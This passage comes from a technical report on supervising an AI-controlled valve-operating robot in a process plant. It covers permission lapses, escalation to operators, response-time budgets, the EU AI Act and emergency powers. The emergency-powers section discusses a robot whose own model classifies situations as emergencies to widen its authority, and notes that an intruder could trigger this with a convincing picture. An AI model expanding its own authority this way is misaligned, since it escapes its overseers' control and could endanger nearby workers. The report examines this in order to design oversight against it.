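| 1.5 seconds | 3 | 0.004% | 2 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 20 | Almost none | 10.5 seconds |

The last column assumes that the renewals stop when the supervisor withdraws the release. With the ten-second permission, R1 could finish closing a half-closed valve before the permission lapsed. The 1.5-second permission is a good compromise on these figures, but the figures are optimistic because real signal losses come in bursts. If R1 drives behind a steel vessel and loses the signal for five seconds, every permission shorter than that will lapse. A site should measure the dropouts at each valve before it sets the interval, and may find that another radio antenna helps more than a longer permission.

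A renewal must also show that the authority still exists. If the fleet software sends renewals automatically every half second, they show only that its computer is running. The software should renew R1's permission only while the supervisor's release is in effect, and never extend it past 13:26, when the approval expires.

The Machinery Regulation requires remote-controlled mobile machinery to stop automatically if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. More generally, losing or regaining a connection must not lead to a hazardous situation. When the connection returns, R1 should therefore report its state and wait for the control-room operator.

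R1 has to store its exit state on board, since nobody can send it one after the link has dropped. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026) reports that a humanoid at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026 fell on its back and thrashed its arms and legs after its remote control failed. Engineers tried to hold it down and seemed to have trouble switching it off. The account rests largely on videos, so the cause is uncertain, but a robot needs a stop that works without the radio and that people can reach while its limbs are moving.

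### Robots that fall when the power goes off

R1 stands on a wide wheeled base and stays upright without power. A two-legged robot balances by constantly correcting its posture, so a category 0 stop can make it fall on the person who pressed the button. Mint reports that some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms). A category 2 stop keeps such a robot standing but leaves its motors under the control of a system that may be faulty.

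Manufacturers are trying to give these robots a safer way to stop. Agility's Digit 5 can squat into a sitting position when someone comes very close, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*. Agility expects to give customers early access in the first half of 2027. Neura Robotics told Mint that after a fault, its 176-pound 4NE1 first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself. These are the companies' own descriptions. Squatting would be a good way to stop a robot that has lost its permission to act but still works properly. However, it requires power and working knees, so people still need to keep clear in case of a fault.

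No existing international safety standard fully covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced. According to the British standards body BSI, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial settings. A planned standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover these robots, whether they have legs or wheels. ISO's *Robotics* lists it as a committee draft. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that work began after formal approval in May 2025, that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are involved, and that publication is planned for about May 2028. TecnoAndroid wrote in September 2026 that the committee was still reviewing the draft, which would then go to a vote of 89 member countries.

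Even once published, the standard won't resolve this problem for a pump bay, because the draft excludes potentially explosive environments and covers only the robot, leaving its integration into a workplace to a separate Part 2. For a job like closing HV-101, where legs offer little advantage, a site can avoid the problem by choosing a robot with a stable base.

### Withdrawing permission at random

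Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing a system by withdrawing its authorization at random points and comparing the result to the approved exit plan. Testers could do this with R1 on a practice valve with no liquid behind it. In each run, a test program withdraws the permission at a random moment, and the testers check the position of the arm, the grip, the report to the control room and the block on the pump. They should repeat the test with the radio switched off, so that the permission has to lapse by itself.

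If 300 runs produce no wrong exit, the testers can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate under these conditions is below about 1 percent (3 ÷ 300). But random withdrawals rarely fall in short phases of the job. If R1 needs one second of a 60-second job to close its fingers around the wheel, 60 random withdrawals have a 36 percent chance of all missing that second. The testers should therefore also withdraw permission at the moments they expect to be awkward.

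They also need to measure the delay from the supervisor's command to the moment the wheel stops, because the command passes through the server, the radio and the gate before the arm reacts. An independent sensor on the handwheel is better than R1's log. As *Open Questions in Physical AI Safety* points out, a log records the robot's own estimate of what happened. The longest delay matters more than the average. If 299 runs take one second and one takes nine, the average is still 1.03 seconds, but in the slow run R1 would have almost closed a half-closed valve.

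Gill-Lakhowal advises sites to record this delay, who approved the exit, and what authority existed throughout the action. For R1, the record would include the withdrawal at 13:22:10, the wheel coming to rest about a second later, and the exit permission that covered the stop and the grip on the wheel afterwards.

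## Escalation to human operators

When R1 encounters a situation that the site's engineers didn't expect, it has to escalate the decision to a person with the authority to make it. For instance, R1 might arrive at P-101 and find liquid running from the seal, which its job file doesn't mention. Escalation differs from the approval gate at HV-101, which covers a decision the engineers expected.

### When R1 has to hand over a decision

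At least five kinds of event should make R1 escalate:

| Trigger | Example in pump bay 1 | What detects it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing permission | The job turns out to need a second valve closed | R1's gate | Shift supervisor |
| Unexpected plant state | Liquid runs from the seal of P-101 | Camera model or plant instrument | Control-room operator |
| Conflicting instructions | The job file says to close HV-101, but a sign on the wheel says to keep it open | Camera model and gate | Shift supervisor |
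| Doubt about the equipment | R1's map shows HV-101, but its wrist reader finds another tag | Gate | Field operator at the valve |
| Failed action | The wheel jams after three of its usual eight turns | Turn counter and torque sensor | Field operator at the valve |

Escalated decisions should go to someone who has the authority to make them and can get the information R1 lacks. Sending every case to the control room would be simpler, but the operator there can't tell whether grit has jammed a valve.

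When instructions conflict, R1 shouldn't automatically follow the newest one or the one from the most senior person, because someone can forge both the time and the sender. R1 may try again if its fingers slipped off the wheel, but it shouldn't turn harder if the wheel is jammed.

### Why the model's confidence is not enough

It is useful for the AI model to ask for help whenever it is unsure, and Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark tests for this, but some triggers for escalation have nothing to do with uncertainty. Eide and Holt give the example of a care-home resident who tells a robot to give her her insulin. The robot may be able to identify the insulin and hand it over easily, but medication is outside its authority, so it should refuse, call the nursing staff and record the exchange.

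The model may also be confident and wrong. Suppose it identifies 1,000 valves and gets 20 wrong, with low confidence in half of its errors and in 5 percent of its 980 correct answers. R1 then calls for help 59 times, 49 of them needlessly, and goes ahead with 10 wrong valves. Setting a lower confidence threshold for calling for help would reduce the needless calls but let more errors through. Adding a tag reader that independently catches 99 of every 100 wrong valves would cut the remaining errors from 10 in 1,000 to about one in 10,000.

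Low confidence should therefore be an additional trigger, and high confidence should never cancel one of the others.

### The time test

Asking a person helps only if her answer takes effect before the harm occurs. The time available is the process safety time. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, from an association of industrial equipment users, defines it as the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event, if the safety function doesn't act. An escalation is fast enough if:

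Detection + notification + decision + action < process safety time

Take an invented hazard that matures in 180 seconds. R1 needs 10 seconds to detect the fault, and its message needs 20 seconds to reach the control-room operator and get her attention. She takes 120 seconds to understand the situation and decide, and carrying out her decision takes another 60:

10 + 20 + 120 + 60 = 210 seconds

Her decision takes effect 30 seconds too late. To meet the deadline, she would have to make a 120-second decision in 90 seconds.

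A hazard that develops faster than an operator can respond needs automatic protection, such as a trip that stops a pump when its inlet pressure falls. An approval request can't replace the trip, and the trip must not wait for an answer. The robot should still send its message so that the operator knows why the pump has stopped.

R1 would need only 70 seconds if it could act without asking an operator. But R1's AI model would then serve as the safeguard, and nobody can yet give a credible failure rate for that model.

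Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, describe how an engineering company estimates the time available after an alarm:

PST = (PV_haz − PV_sp) ÷ rate of change

PV_haz is the pressure, temperature or level at which the hazardous event occurs, and PV_sp is the value that sets off the alarm. In one of the paper's cases, a distillation column has an alarm at 0.9 bar above atmospheric pressure and a design limit of 5.3 bar. If the pressure rose at a hypothetical 0.5 bar per minute, the operator would have (5.3 − 0.9) ÷ 0.5 = 8.8 minutes before the column reached its design limit.

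This formula measures time from the alarm, whereas the standard definition measures it from the failure. A site that uses this formula should therefore leave detection time out of the sum.

Akintoye and Harrow checked their estimates by simulating a plant that makes para-xylene, a raw material for plastics. They modelled an overheating compressor, the column under rising pressure and the column running low on liquid. In all three cases, the time available was well below the 20 to 30 minutes that the 2007 edition of EEMUA's alarm guide recommended as the minimum for responding to a safety alarm, and they concluded that an alarm would not be effective protection. The guide is now in its fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024), so a site should check the current recommendation.

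The gap between 210 seconds and 20 minutes is large because the time test gives only the minimum for one operator who does everything right. HSE puts the typical failure rate for operator action at one in ten, and the best at one in a hundred. *Can Your Operators Respond Quickly Enough to Safety Alarms?*, a paper from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, reports that a disproportionate share of process safety incidents involved operator actions that came too late or didn't go as planned.

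If a site still wants to count an operator's response as protection against a major accident, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the equipment she uses as one safety function. That function has to meet the standard for safety instrumented systems if the site claims that it reduces the risk more than tenfold. For a leak that only R1 has seen, the function would include R1's camera, its AI model and the radio link. It is safer to treat R1's calls as an extra warning and claim no risk reduction for them.

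### The message

HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* says that every alarm should have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out. An escalation needs more explanation than an ordinary alarm because the operator may never have seen the situation before. The operator needs to know which equipment is involved, what the robot has observed, what it proposes to do, what happens if the operator waits, and how much time is left.

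At 13:11, the field operator who checked the discharge valve saw no leak. R1 arrives five minutes later, before it has asked for approval to close HV-101, and finds liquid running from the pump's seal. The pump has stopped, but liquid still flows in through the open suction valve. The control-room operator receives this invented message:

| Item | Message at 13:16 |
|---|---|
| Equipment | Pump P-101, shaft seal; tag read at the pump |
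| Observed | Liquid running from the seal, pool growing; seen by R1's camera only, picture attached |
| Plant state | Motor stopped since 12:52; HV-101 open; discharge valve shut at 13:11 |
| Proposed action | R1 closes HV-101, which cuts off the feed to the leak |
| Effect of waiting | Liquid reaches the open floor drain, 2 metres from the pool |
| Time left | About 8 minutes; answer needed by 13:22 |
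| R1 now | Backing away from the pump, hand empty |
| If nobody answers | Call goes to the shift supervisor at 13:18 |

The time left is calculated with a similar formula. The edge of the pool is 2 metres from the drain and advances by about 0.25 metres per minute, so it should reach the drain in about 8 minutes. Notification, decision and action take 200 seconds, so a person has time to decide. The estimate is rough because the leak may get worse, so the 13:22 deadline includes a minute of margin in addition to the minute needed to act.

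The message separates camera observations from instrument readings. As in an approval request, the gate fills in the plant state, but the description of the leak comes from an AI model, which might mistake rainwater for a leak. The operator can check the description against the picture.

She can agree, refuse or choose something else. If she agrees, her answer can also serve as the approval R1 needs for the valve, provided it meets the same conditions. If she knows the liquid is too dangerous for R1 to go near, she can send people with the right equipment. If she declares an emergency, different rules on command apply.

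### What R1 does while it waits

LEA, the authorization scheme that requires robots to earn their autonomy, has a fallback ladder for such cases. According to Eide and Holt, the robot must go through five steps whenever something exceptional happens:

| Step | Requirement | R1 at the leaking pump |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Secure any held object | Nothing to do, since the hand is empty |
| F2 | Announce its status | Light and spoken warning for anyone nearby |
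| F3 | Withdraw to a safe position | Move back 5 metres, clear of the pool and the escape route |
| F4 | Notify the responsible person | Message to the control-room operator |
| F5 | Wait for human intervention | Keep the camera on the leak and update the message |

A robot that skips the escalation steps and happens to get out of trouble is still marked down. This is sensible because the same improvisation might do damage next time.

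This order of steps suits a robot carrying a meal tray better than one beside a leak. If R1 takes 40 seconds over the first three steps, the operator gets the message 40 seconds later, and the total in the earlier example rises from 210 to 250 seconds. R1 should send the message immediately and carry out the other steps while the operator reads it.

Withdrawing can also be a mistake. If robot R1 is holding valve HV-101 half closed when a problem occurs, its exit state may require it to keep its grip until a field operator takes over. The site therefore has to define a safe position for each phase of a job.

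The ladder Eide and Holt describe ends with waiting and sets no time limit. A plant needs one, because the leak continues whether or not anyone has read the message. If the control-room operator hasn't answered by 13:18, the call goes to the shift supervisor, and at 13:20 an audible alarm sounds in the control room and on the field operators' radios. An automatic receipt from the control-room operator's screen shouldn't stop this sequence, since it doesn't show that she has read the message.

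If nobody answers, R1 stays where it is. Its authority must not grow because people are busy. The engineers may decide in advance that R1 should close HV-101 after six minutes without an answer if P-101 has stopped. They have to write this into the grant, with all its conditions, and whoever approves the grant is responsible for the decision. Otherwise the plant has to rely on protection that doesn't involve R1, such as a liquid detector that closes the drain.

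### How many calls an operator can handle

The operator may need more than the 120 seconds allowed for a decision if she is busy, and alarm standards give some idea of how often that will happen. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) draws on two, the American standard ISA-18.2 and the EEMUA 191 guide cited above. It defines a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes, ending when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The long-run target is about one alarm in ten minutes per operator console, and more than two counts as poor. Floods should take up less than 1 percent of the time.

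The target is low because an operator needs ten minutes on average to assess a problem, correct it and see the process recover. Chemical Engineering's *Understand cure high alarm rates* says that people may be able to handle ten alarms in ten minutes, but only briefly and only if the alarms are simple. It also reports that rates in the hundreds, lasting for hours, are common.

A call from a robot takes at least as much attention as an alarm, so it should count towards the same limit. In a plant with one alarm every ten minutes, ten robots that each call once an hour would raise the rate to about 2.7 every ten minutes, which is poor. If all ten robots lost their radio link together and each called separately, one more alarm from the plant would be enough to cause an alarm flood. The fleet software should combine such calls into one message, but report R1's leak separately because it needs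 its own decision.

Even a moderate number of calls can make an operator respond too late. Suppose training and a better display cut her decision time from 120 to 60 seconds, reducing the total response time to 150 seconds. That seems to leave a 30-second margin for a hazard that allows 180 seconds. But if robots call at random six times an hour and each call takes her two minutes, she is busy 20 percent of the time. One call in five then has to wait, for about 75 seconds on average, and most of those waits exceed the 30-second margin.

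These thresholds come from process alarms, and they may be too generous for robots. An alarm usually refers to a measurement the operator knows, whereas a call from R1 may require her to interpret a camera image of a place she hasn't visited that day.

*Safety framework aircraft automation*, from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, notes that automation may reduce a pilot's workload in normal flight but increase it when something fails. Pilots' proficiency also depends on how often they perform a task. Similarly, an operator who takes control of R1 only when it is in trouble will get the hardest cases and little practice, so a site should have her drive it regularly on easy jobs. Timing her in unannounced drills would also give the site a better figure for the time test than an office estimate.

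### The joint guidance of December 2025

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the most direct official advice on AI in plants. Operational technology means programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment. CISA wrote the voluntary guidance with other US agencies and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

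It says that people are responsible for functional safety and that large language models "almost certainly" shouldn't make safety decisions in such systems. It advises operators to limit how far AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop. It also suggests that when AI changes control logic, safety thresholds, other sensors or a change of state should trigger human intervention. These triggers are external, as R1 requires, and don't depend on the model's confidence.

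CISA also warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. It asks for failsafes that return a process to conventional automation or manual control, and for thresholds at which the plant stops using the AI. Staff must know how to bypass or replace the AI system and keep the skills to work without it. At P-101, this means a field operator must be able to reach HV-101 and close it by hand, even if R1 has broken down in front of it.

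The guidance doesn't fully cover a robot like R1, which combines a language model with a hand that can operate a valve. It places language models mainly in business networks, where they work on data exported from the plant, and predictive models closer to the equipment. The advice still applies, but each site will have to work out the details, including how long each human decision may take.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

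Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop the system in a safe state. Another article requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

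Article 14 sets no response time, but a provider would struggle to call oversight effective if the overseer regularly had only 90 seconds to make a decision that takes 120.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. According to the law firm Freshfields, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms the first date.

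Freshfields also lists machinery under the second date, but the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains that the Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the Act where the high-risk duties no longer apply directly. The European Commission must instead write those duties into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. It has until August 2028, according to Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, an opinion piece that criticizes the change. In the meantime, manufacturers may rely on standards adopted under the AI Act, as EUROGIP's *Machinery regulation 2023 1230 what the digital omnibus on AI changes* reports.

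Article 14's requirements will therefore apply to R1, as a machine, through the Machinery Regulation. That regulation's own rules on supervising autonomous mobile machines apply from January 2027. A gas or water utility should check whether its robot's AI counts as a safety component of critical infrastructure. If it does, the December 2027 date may apply to it directly.

### When oversight only assigns blame

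If R1 calls the operator about the 180-second hazard, she can't prevent the harm, but the log will record the decision as hers. One objection to human oversight is that a person without the time or information to decide is there only to take the blame.

Social Europe describes a similar case, in which a forklift's AI fails to recognize a colleague and doesn't brake. The driver manages to stop in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. If he had been slower, he could not have shown that the failure wasn't his. The article concludes that accountability must rest with those who design, make and deploy such systems, not with workers.

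The objection holds for the 180-second hazard, but it is much weaker for the leak at P-101. There, the operator has several minutes, a picture and the state of the valves, and R1 will carry out her decision. She may also have information that R1 lacks, such as what the liquid is. A site can use the objection to test each kind of escalation. If a competent person couldn't reach a different answer from the robot's in the time available, or couldn't put it into effect, the site shouldn't record the operator as the decision-maker.

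The operator must also be free to refuse a request. Operators who have to justify every production delay will tend to approve requests even when they have plenty of time to decide, and those who receive many requests may approve them out of habit.

Operators mishandle some calls even under good conditions. At HSE's typical failure rate, an operator who gets 50 important calls a year will mishandle about five. Disciplining her for one of them won't change the rate, which depends on the alarms, staffing and message design. The engineers and managers who chose to rely on her response are answerable for those factors, but she is answerable if she ignored a call despite having time, a clear message and no competing alarms.

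For each escalation, the log should show investigators who replied, how much time the operator had left to respond when the message arrived, what the operator's screen showed, and how many other calls and alarms were waiting.

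## What changes in an emergency

An emergency should take away most of R1's permissions and add a few. Its ordinary permissions are based on the plant's usual condition, with clear corridors and valves in their recorded positions, and none of that is certain in a gas leak. But R1 may also be able to close a valve that no person can safely reach, or it may need to move because it is parked in an escape route.

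In an emergency, the ordinary grants lapse and a short list of emergency grants, which engineers wrote and approved beforehand, takes effect. The decision rule still applies, and all six of its terms must still be true.

### Permissions by plant state

For R1, an invented set of permissions could look like this:

| Plant state | What R1 may do | Who commands R1 | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|---|
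| Normal work | Jobs under its current grants | Fleet software, on the shift supervisor's authority | Lockout, an upset or an emergency |
| Maintenance on P-101 | What its grants allow, except in pump bay 1 or on controls that could send energy to P-101 | Fleet software | All personal locks are off the box and the supervisor takes the pump back |
| Process upset | Leave its current action in the approved exit state; inspect if asked | Control-room operator | She confirms that the process is stable |
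| Declared emergency | Clear escape routes, send pictures, carry out listed emergency actions | Incident commander, through the control-room operator | Incident commander |
| Recovery | Inspect; no valve work without a new grant | Shift supervisor | Supervisor, one area at a time |

Two states can apply at once. If gas escapes while P-101 is locked out, R1 may do only what both rows allow, so it still may not enter the pump bay or go near the mechanics' locks.

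### Who may declare an emergency

*The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (2015) require the internal emergency plan of a major-hazard site in Britain to give the name or position of anyone authorized to start emergency procedures. The plan must also identify the person in charge of limiting the accident's effects on the site. At R1's plant, the control-room operator and the shift supervisor could both be authorized to declare an emergency.

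People can weigh evidence that no detector measures, such as a call from a mechanic who smells gas. But they may be slow, so the fire and gas detection system should be able to declare an emergency too. Suppose three gas detectors cover pump bay 1. Each has a 10 percent chance of missing a leak and a 1 percent chance of a false alarm on any given day, and their errors are independent:

| What triggers a response | Leaks missed | False alarms |
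|---|---|---|
| Any one detector | 0.1% | About 11 a year |
| Any two of the three | 2.8% | About one in 9 years |

One detector should be enough to send the mechanics out of the bay and halt R1's ordinary work, because a false alarm would then cause only a delay. The system should wait for a second detector before it stops pumps or widens R1's permissions by activating its emergency list.

A trip by the safety instrumented system isn't always an emergency. If low inlet pressure stops the neighbouring pump, the plant has an upset, and the operator may have the pump running again in ten minutes. Engineers should decide in advance which trips also declare an emergency, such as one that shuts down the whole area. R1's gate should receive the declaration directly from the plant's systems, without relying on the AI model to detect a siren or read a message.

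### When a robot's own judgement widens its powers

R1's AI model should never be able to declare an emergency that gives R1 more authority. Suppose the site adopted this rule:

Allowed′ = Allowed ∨ E

Here E is true whenever R1's model classifies the situation as an emergency. The gate could then refuse an action only when the model did not classify the situation as an emergency, so the limit would depend on the classification it was meant to check.

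Under such a rule, even a very accurate model would usually give R1 extra powers without cause, because real emergencies are rare. If the model checked its surroundings once a minute and wrongly detected an emergency once in 10,000 checks, it would raise about 53 false alarms a year (525,600 ÷ 10,000). If the plant had one real emergency in ten years, R1 would gain extra powers without cause more than 500 times for each real emergency.

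If R1 mistakes steam for smoke, that error gives it permission to shut a valve and could also lead it to shut the wrong one. An intruder would no longer need to forge a grant, since a convincing picture of a fire or a false message might be enough.

The best argument for letting R1 judge for itself whether there is an emergency is that nobody else may see it. A detector can fail, or the site may not have fitted one, and R1's camera may show a mechanic lying beside the pump. Most people would forgive a field operator who broke a rule to help him. R1 can still call the control room and send a picture, and the operator there can declare the emergency. That takes time, and in some accidents somebody will be injured because of the delay. The site has to weigh those injuries against hundreds of false emergencies in which R1 would have been free to operate equipment around people.

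R1 can still use its judgement to narrow its own permissions, as its camera model's veto does at HV-101, or to raise an alarm. American training rules for hazardous releases set this limit for people. An OSHA fact sheet describes responders at the "awareness level" as those who witness or discover a release and start the emergency response. Teamsters' *Hazardous Waste Operations and Emergency Response* explains that starting the response is their only responsibility.

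R1 fits that level well. Its alarm should go to the control-room operator, who can sound the siren. If the alarm set off the siren directly, it would cause 53 needless evacuations a year, and people would soon stop evacuating.

### The incident commander

Under the US emergency response rule, 29 CFR 1910.120(q), the senior emergency response official who responds takes charge of the site's incident command system. That official then coordinates all responders and their communications, assisted by the senior official present from each employer, according to OSHA's *Safety Aspects*. The command system should exist before the accident. OSHA expects the senior official only to take charge and start carrying out a prepared plan, according to the explanation reproduced in SAFTENG's *OSHA’s emergency response expectations in 1910.120*.

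According to the training firm National Environmental Trainers, even an awareness-level responder may hold command at first, and command then passes to more senior and better trained people as they arrive. R1 should never hold command, even if it reaches the leak first, because the commander decides what R1 may do.

At P-101, the shift supervisor could take command until the fire brigade's officer arrives. The officer probably doesn't know R1's controls, so the control-room operator should keep operating the robot on the officer's orders. That way, the gate receives start commands from the same source even when the commander changes. The log should record each change of commander, because investigators will want to know whose order R1 was carrying out.

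According to the trade magazine ISHN, the incident commander must also appoint a safety official, who can override the commander and alter, suspend or end operations when people are in imminent danger. R1's operator should therefore obey a halt order from the safety official without waiting for the commander to confirm it.

Plant staff who shut valves during a release are a harder case because they know the equipment but may not have a firefighter's training. OSHA (2003) gives turning valves as an example of the limited action that process operators take in a release. In a later letter, OSHA (2004) based the rules on where the valve is. Operators who close valves outside the danger area before they evacuate are not under the incident commander. Those who act inside it must first notify the command system, which puts them under the commander's control. They may do only what their duties and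 current training cover.

The danger area can also shrink. OSHA said in 1991 that responders trained only for defensive action might be allowed to shut a valve at a fire if firefighting had left the valve outside the danger area.

These letters concern employees, but a site can apply the same boundary to R1. Outside the danger area, R1 can take a listed action before a commander is in place. Inside it, R1 should move only on the commander's order, because it could block a rescue team or ignite the gas. The plan has to specify how the gate receives the boundary's location. Until someone has drawn the boundary, the gate should treat the whole bay as the danger area.

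### Robots, lifts and doors in a fire

Some buildings already change robots' permissions when a fire alarm sounds. At Tampines Regional Library in Singapore, robots that clean and scan bookshelves use Open-RMF, open-source software that lets robots of different makes share lifts, doors and corridors. RMF@TRL's *Lift and Doors Integration* describes a lift mode for robots in which the lift ignores new calls from people pressing its buttons.

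The building's fire alarm is connected directly to the lift. When the alarm sounds, the lift leaves robot mode, goes to the first floor and keeps its doors open, and its controller ignores every request from the robots' software. That software can't put the lift into fire mode or take it out. According to ROS's *LiftState*, which defines the message that reports a lift's condition, the software can set only the human and robot modes. It can read the others, including fire, but can't set them.

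A fire system should command a door's own controller directly, and its commands should take priority there. If it opened the door through Open-RMF, which normally protects robots' access, the supervising program might shut the door again. OSRF's *Doors* describes how this program passes on only the requests that pass its safety checks and reverses any command that reaches the door by another route, so that the door doesn't close on a robot. OSRF's *Lifts (i.e. Elevators)* describes a similar program for lifts.

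Moving the robots out of the way has proved harder. In Robotics 24/7's *Open-RMF Addresses Growing Robotics Interoperability Needs*, Brian Gerkey of Open Robotics said he wanted robots to pull over to the corridor walls during a fire alarm. In the library's simulation tests, a robot on its normal route drove to a safe parking spot when the alarm sounded, but a robot in the middle of scanning a shelf did not. RMF@TRL's *RMF Systems Engineering Handbook* (2022) describes a workaround in which a person cancels the task by hand. But the project's first requirement was that the system should run without anyone actively monitoring it, so in a real fire there may be nobody to cancel the task.

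ROS's *Changelog for package rmf_fleet_adapter* (2025) records a response to emergency alarms added in 2020, a fix in 2023 for robots that were waiting when the alarm came, and another in 2024 for robots finishing a task. Since May 2025, a site can give different fleets separate fire alarms. Software that runs only in emergencies gets little use, so a plant should test it by triggering the alarm in every phase of R1's work, including while the robot's hand is on a valve.

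Vendors promise the same behaviour in commercial products. Mobile Industrial Robots' *Ensure safe and automated emergency evacuations* advertises a module that sends the company's robots out of predefined zones in a fire. It adds that dealers supply the specifications and that the company takes no responsibility for them, so a buyer should ask for test results.

### Whether robots should have emergency powers

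Getting out of the way is uncontroversial. People disagree about whether a robot should also operate equipment in an emergency.

Wherever the plant can afford it, safety systems should act in an emergency, and R1 should have no emergency powers. A safety instrumented system has a few fixed functions, and engineers know how often its parts fail. R1's model would have to work in smoke and noise, in conditions that barely occur in its training data. Every emergency power also gives an intruder a reason to set off the alarm. If somebody must close a hand valve during a leak, the plant should fit a motor to it and connect it to the safety system. However, old plants have hundreds of hand valves, and until a valve has a motor, a person has to walk towards the leak to close it or leave it open.

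Others would give robots a short list of pre-approved actions that move the plant towards a safe state. It is better for process engineers to choose the valve in advance, with time to study the drawings, than for an operator to choose it while handling dozens of alarms. R1 carries out one fixed action after independent instruments have confirmed the conditions, so it does not have to assess the emergency itself. The British regulations already require the internal plan to describe the action for controlling foreseeable events and the equipment available, so the plan is the obvious place for R1's list.

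A list of permitted emergency actions can fail because the safe state depends on the hazard. Closing a feed line cuts off fuel to a fire, but closing a cooling line may start one. An action should go on the list only if it does no serious harm when the alarm is false, endangers nobody still in the area, and can be reversed by people afterwards.

A third group would let robots act only under a remote operator's direct control. Accidents seldom follow the plan, and a person can look at the damage, change her mind and answer for the decision. Operators controlled the robots remotely in the best-known deployments. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, pilots on ships used underwater robots to try to close the blowout preventer, the stack of valves on top of the well, but they couldn't stop the flow. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, operators drove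 robots into reactor buildings to measure radiation where people could stay only briefly. One robot, Quince, was stranded in Unit 2 that October after its communication cable failed.

Remote control let people work where they could not go, but it didn't ensure that the valve closed or that the connection held. Operators also need time to understand what they see. We can't tell from these accidents how a robot with a list of approved actions would have performed, because people drove the robots throughout.

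For a plant like R1's, the safety system should handle every hazard it can reach. A list of permitted emergency actions is justified for the few hand valves that a person would otherwise have to enter danger to operate, and remote operation is justified for whatever the engineers did not foresee. If the list keeps growing, the plant probably needs more motorized valves.

### Gas at P-101

Suppose that at 14:52 both mechanics are working at the open casing of P-101, and R1 is reading gauges in the corridor outside. The only valve on R1's emergency list is HV-100, a hand valve in that corridor on the pipe that feeds both pumps. R1 may close it if two detectors show gas in the bay, the neighbouring pump has stopped, and there is no gas at HV-100.

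| Time | Plant and people | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 14:52:00 | One detector alarms; the mechanics start to leave | Ordinary work stops; R1 pulls over to the corridor wall |
| 14:52:20 | A second detector alarms, which declares the emergency; the safety system stops the neighbouring pump | The emergency list takes effect |
| 14:52:30 | The mechanics pass R1, leaving their locks on the box | R1 stands still until they have passed |
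| 14:52:45 | Instruments confirm that the pump has stopped and the corridor is free of gas | R1 drives to HV-100 |
| 14:53:30 | The feed to both pumps is off | R1 reports the closed valve and parks |
| 14:54:00 | The shift supervisor takes command | R1 waits for orders from the control room |

Nobody knows yet where the gas is coming from. Liquid may be leaking past HV-101 into the open casing and evaporating, or the neighbouring pump's seal may have failed. Closing HV-100 helps in both cases and would not harm the mechanics if they were still at the pump, so the engineers could approve it in advance. Opening a drain might remove more of the liquid, but it could also pour liquid over someone's feet, so people still make that decision.

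While the bay is empty, the locks still prevent anyone from starting P-101 or opening HV-101 in the confusion. The emergency does not permit R1 or the supervisor to remove them. Two locks on the box don't show where their owners are, though, so the supervisor still needs a head count at the assembly point.

If one mechanic is missing, the supervisor may want to send R1 into the bay to look. In this example, R1 is certified only for places where flammable gas is unlikely, and detectors have already found gas in the bay. The gate should keep R1 out, because a spark from one of its motors could ignite the gas and kill the mechanic. Sending it in anyway would mean defeating an interlock, which takes more than an order over the radio. R1 can point its camera through the entrance from the corridor, as long as the air there stays clear, but the mechanic could still be in the bay even if the camera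 doesn't show anyone.

### Recovery

The incident commander should end the emergency, because responders may still be inside when the alarm stops. The British regulations require the emergency plan to name who may start emergency procedures and who directs the work on site, but not who ends the emergency. A site should add that name to its plan. At P-101, the commander would wait to end the emergency until the gas readings have stayed at zero, the source of the leak is under control and everyone is accounted for. The shift supervisor then takes over the area, which is in recovery and not yet back to normal work.

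Staff need to inspect the plant before they inspect R1. Field operators check the position of every valve in the area, since firefighters may have moved some without telling the control room. Technicians test the gas detectors, which may not read correctly after heavy exposure. The mechanics verify the isolation of P-101 again before they touch the casing, because a leaking HV-101 may have caused the alarm. If a mechanic has gone to hospital, the site has to follow its procedure for a lock whose owner is absent.

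A technician then examines R1 for water, heat damage and worn fingers, and checks that it can still read valve tags and determine its own position, because hoses and barriers may have made its map wrong.

R1's earlier permissions must not resume automatically when the emergency ends. Suppose that at 14:45 the fleet software had given R1 a grant, valid until 16:00, to close a valve elsewhere in the area. If the emergency ends at 15:30, the grant has half an hour left. But the supervisor issued it when the neighbouring pump was running and HV-100 was open, and those conditions no longer exist.

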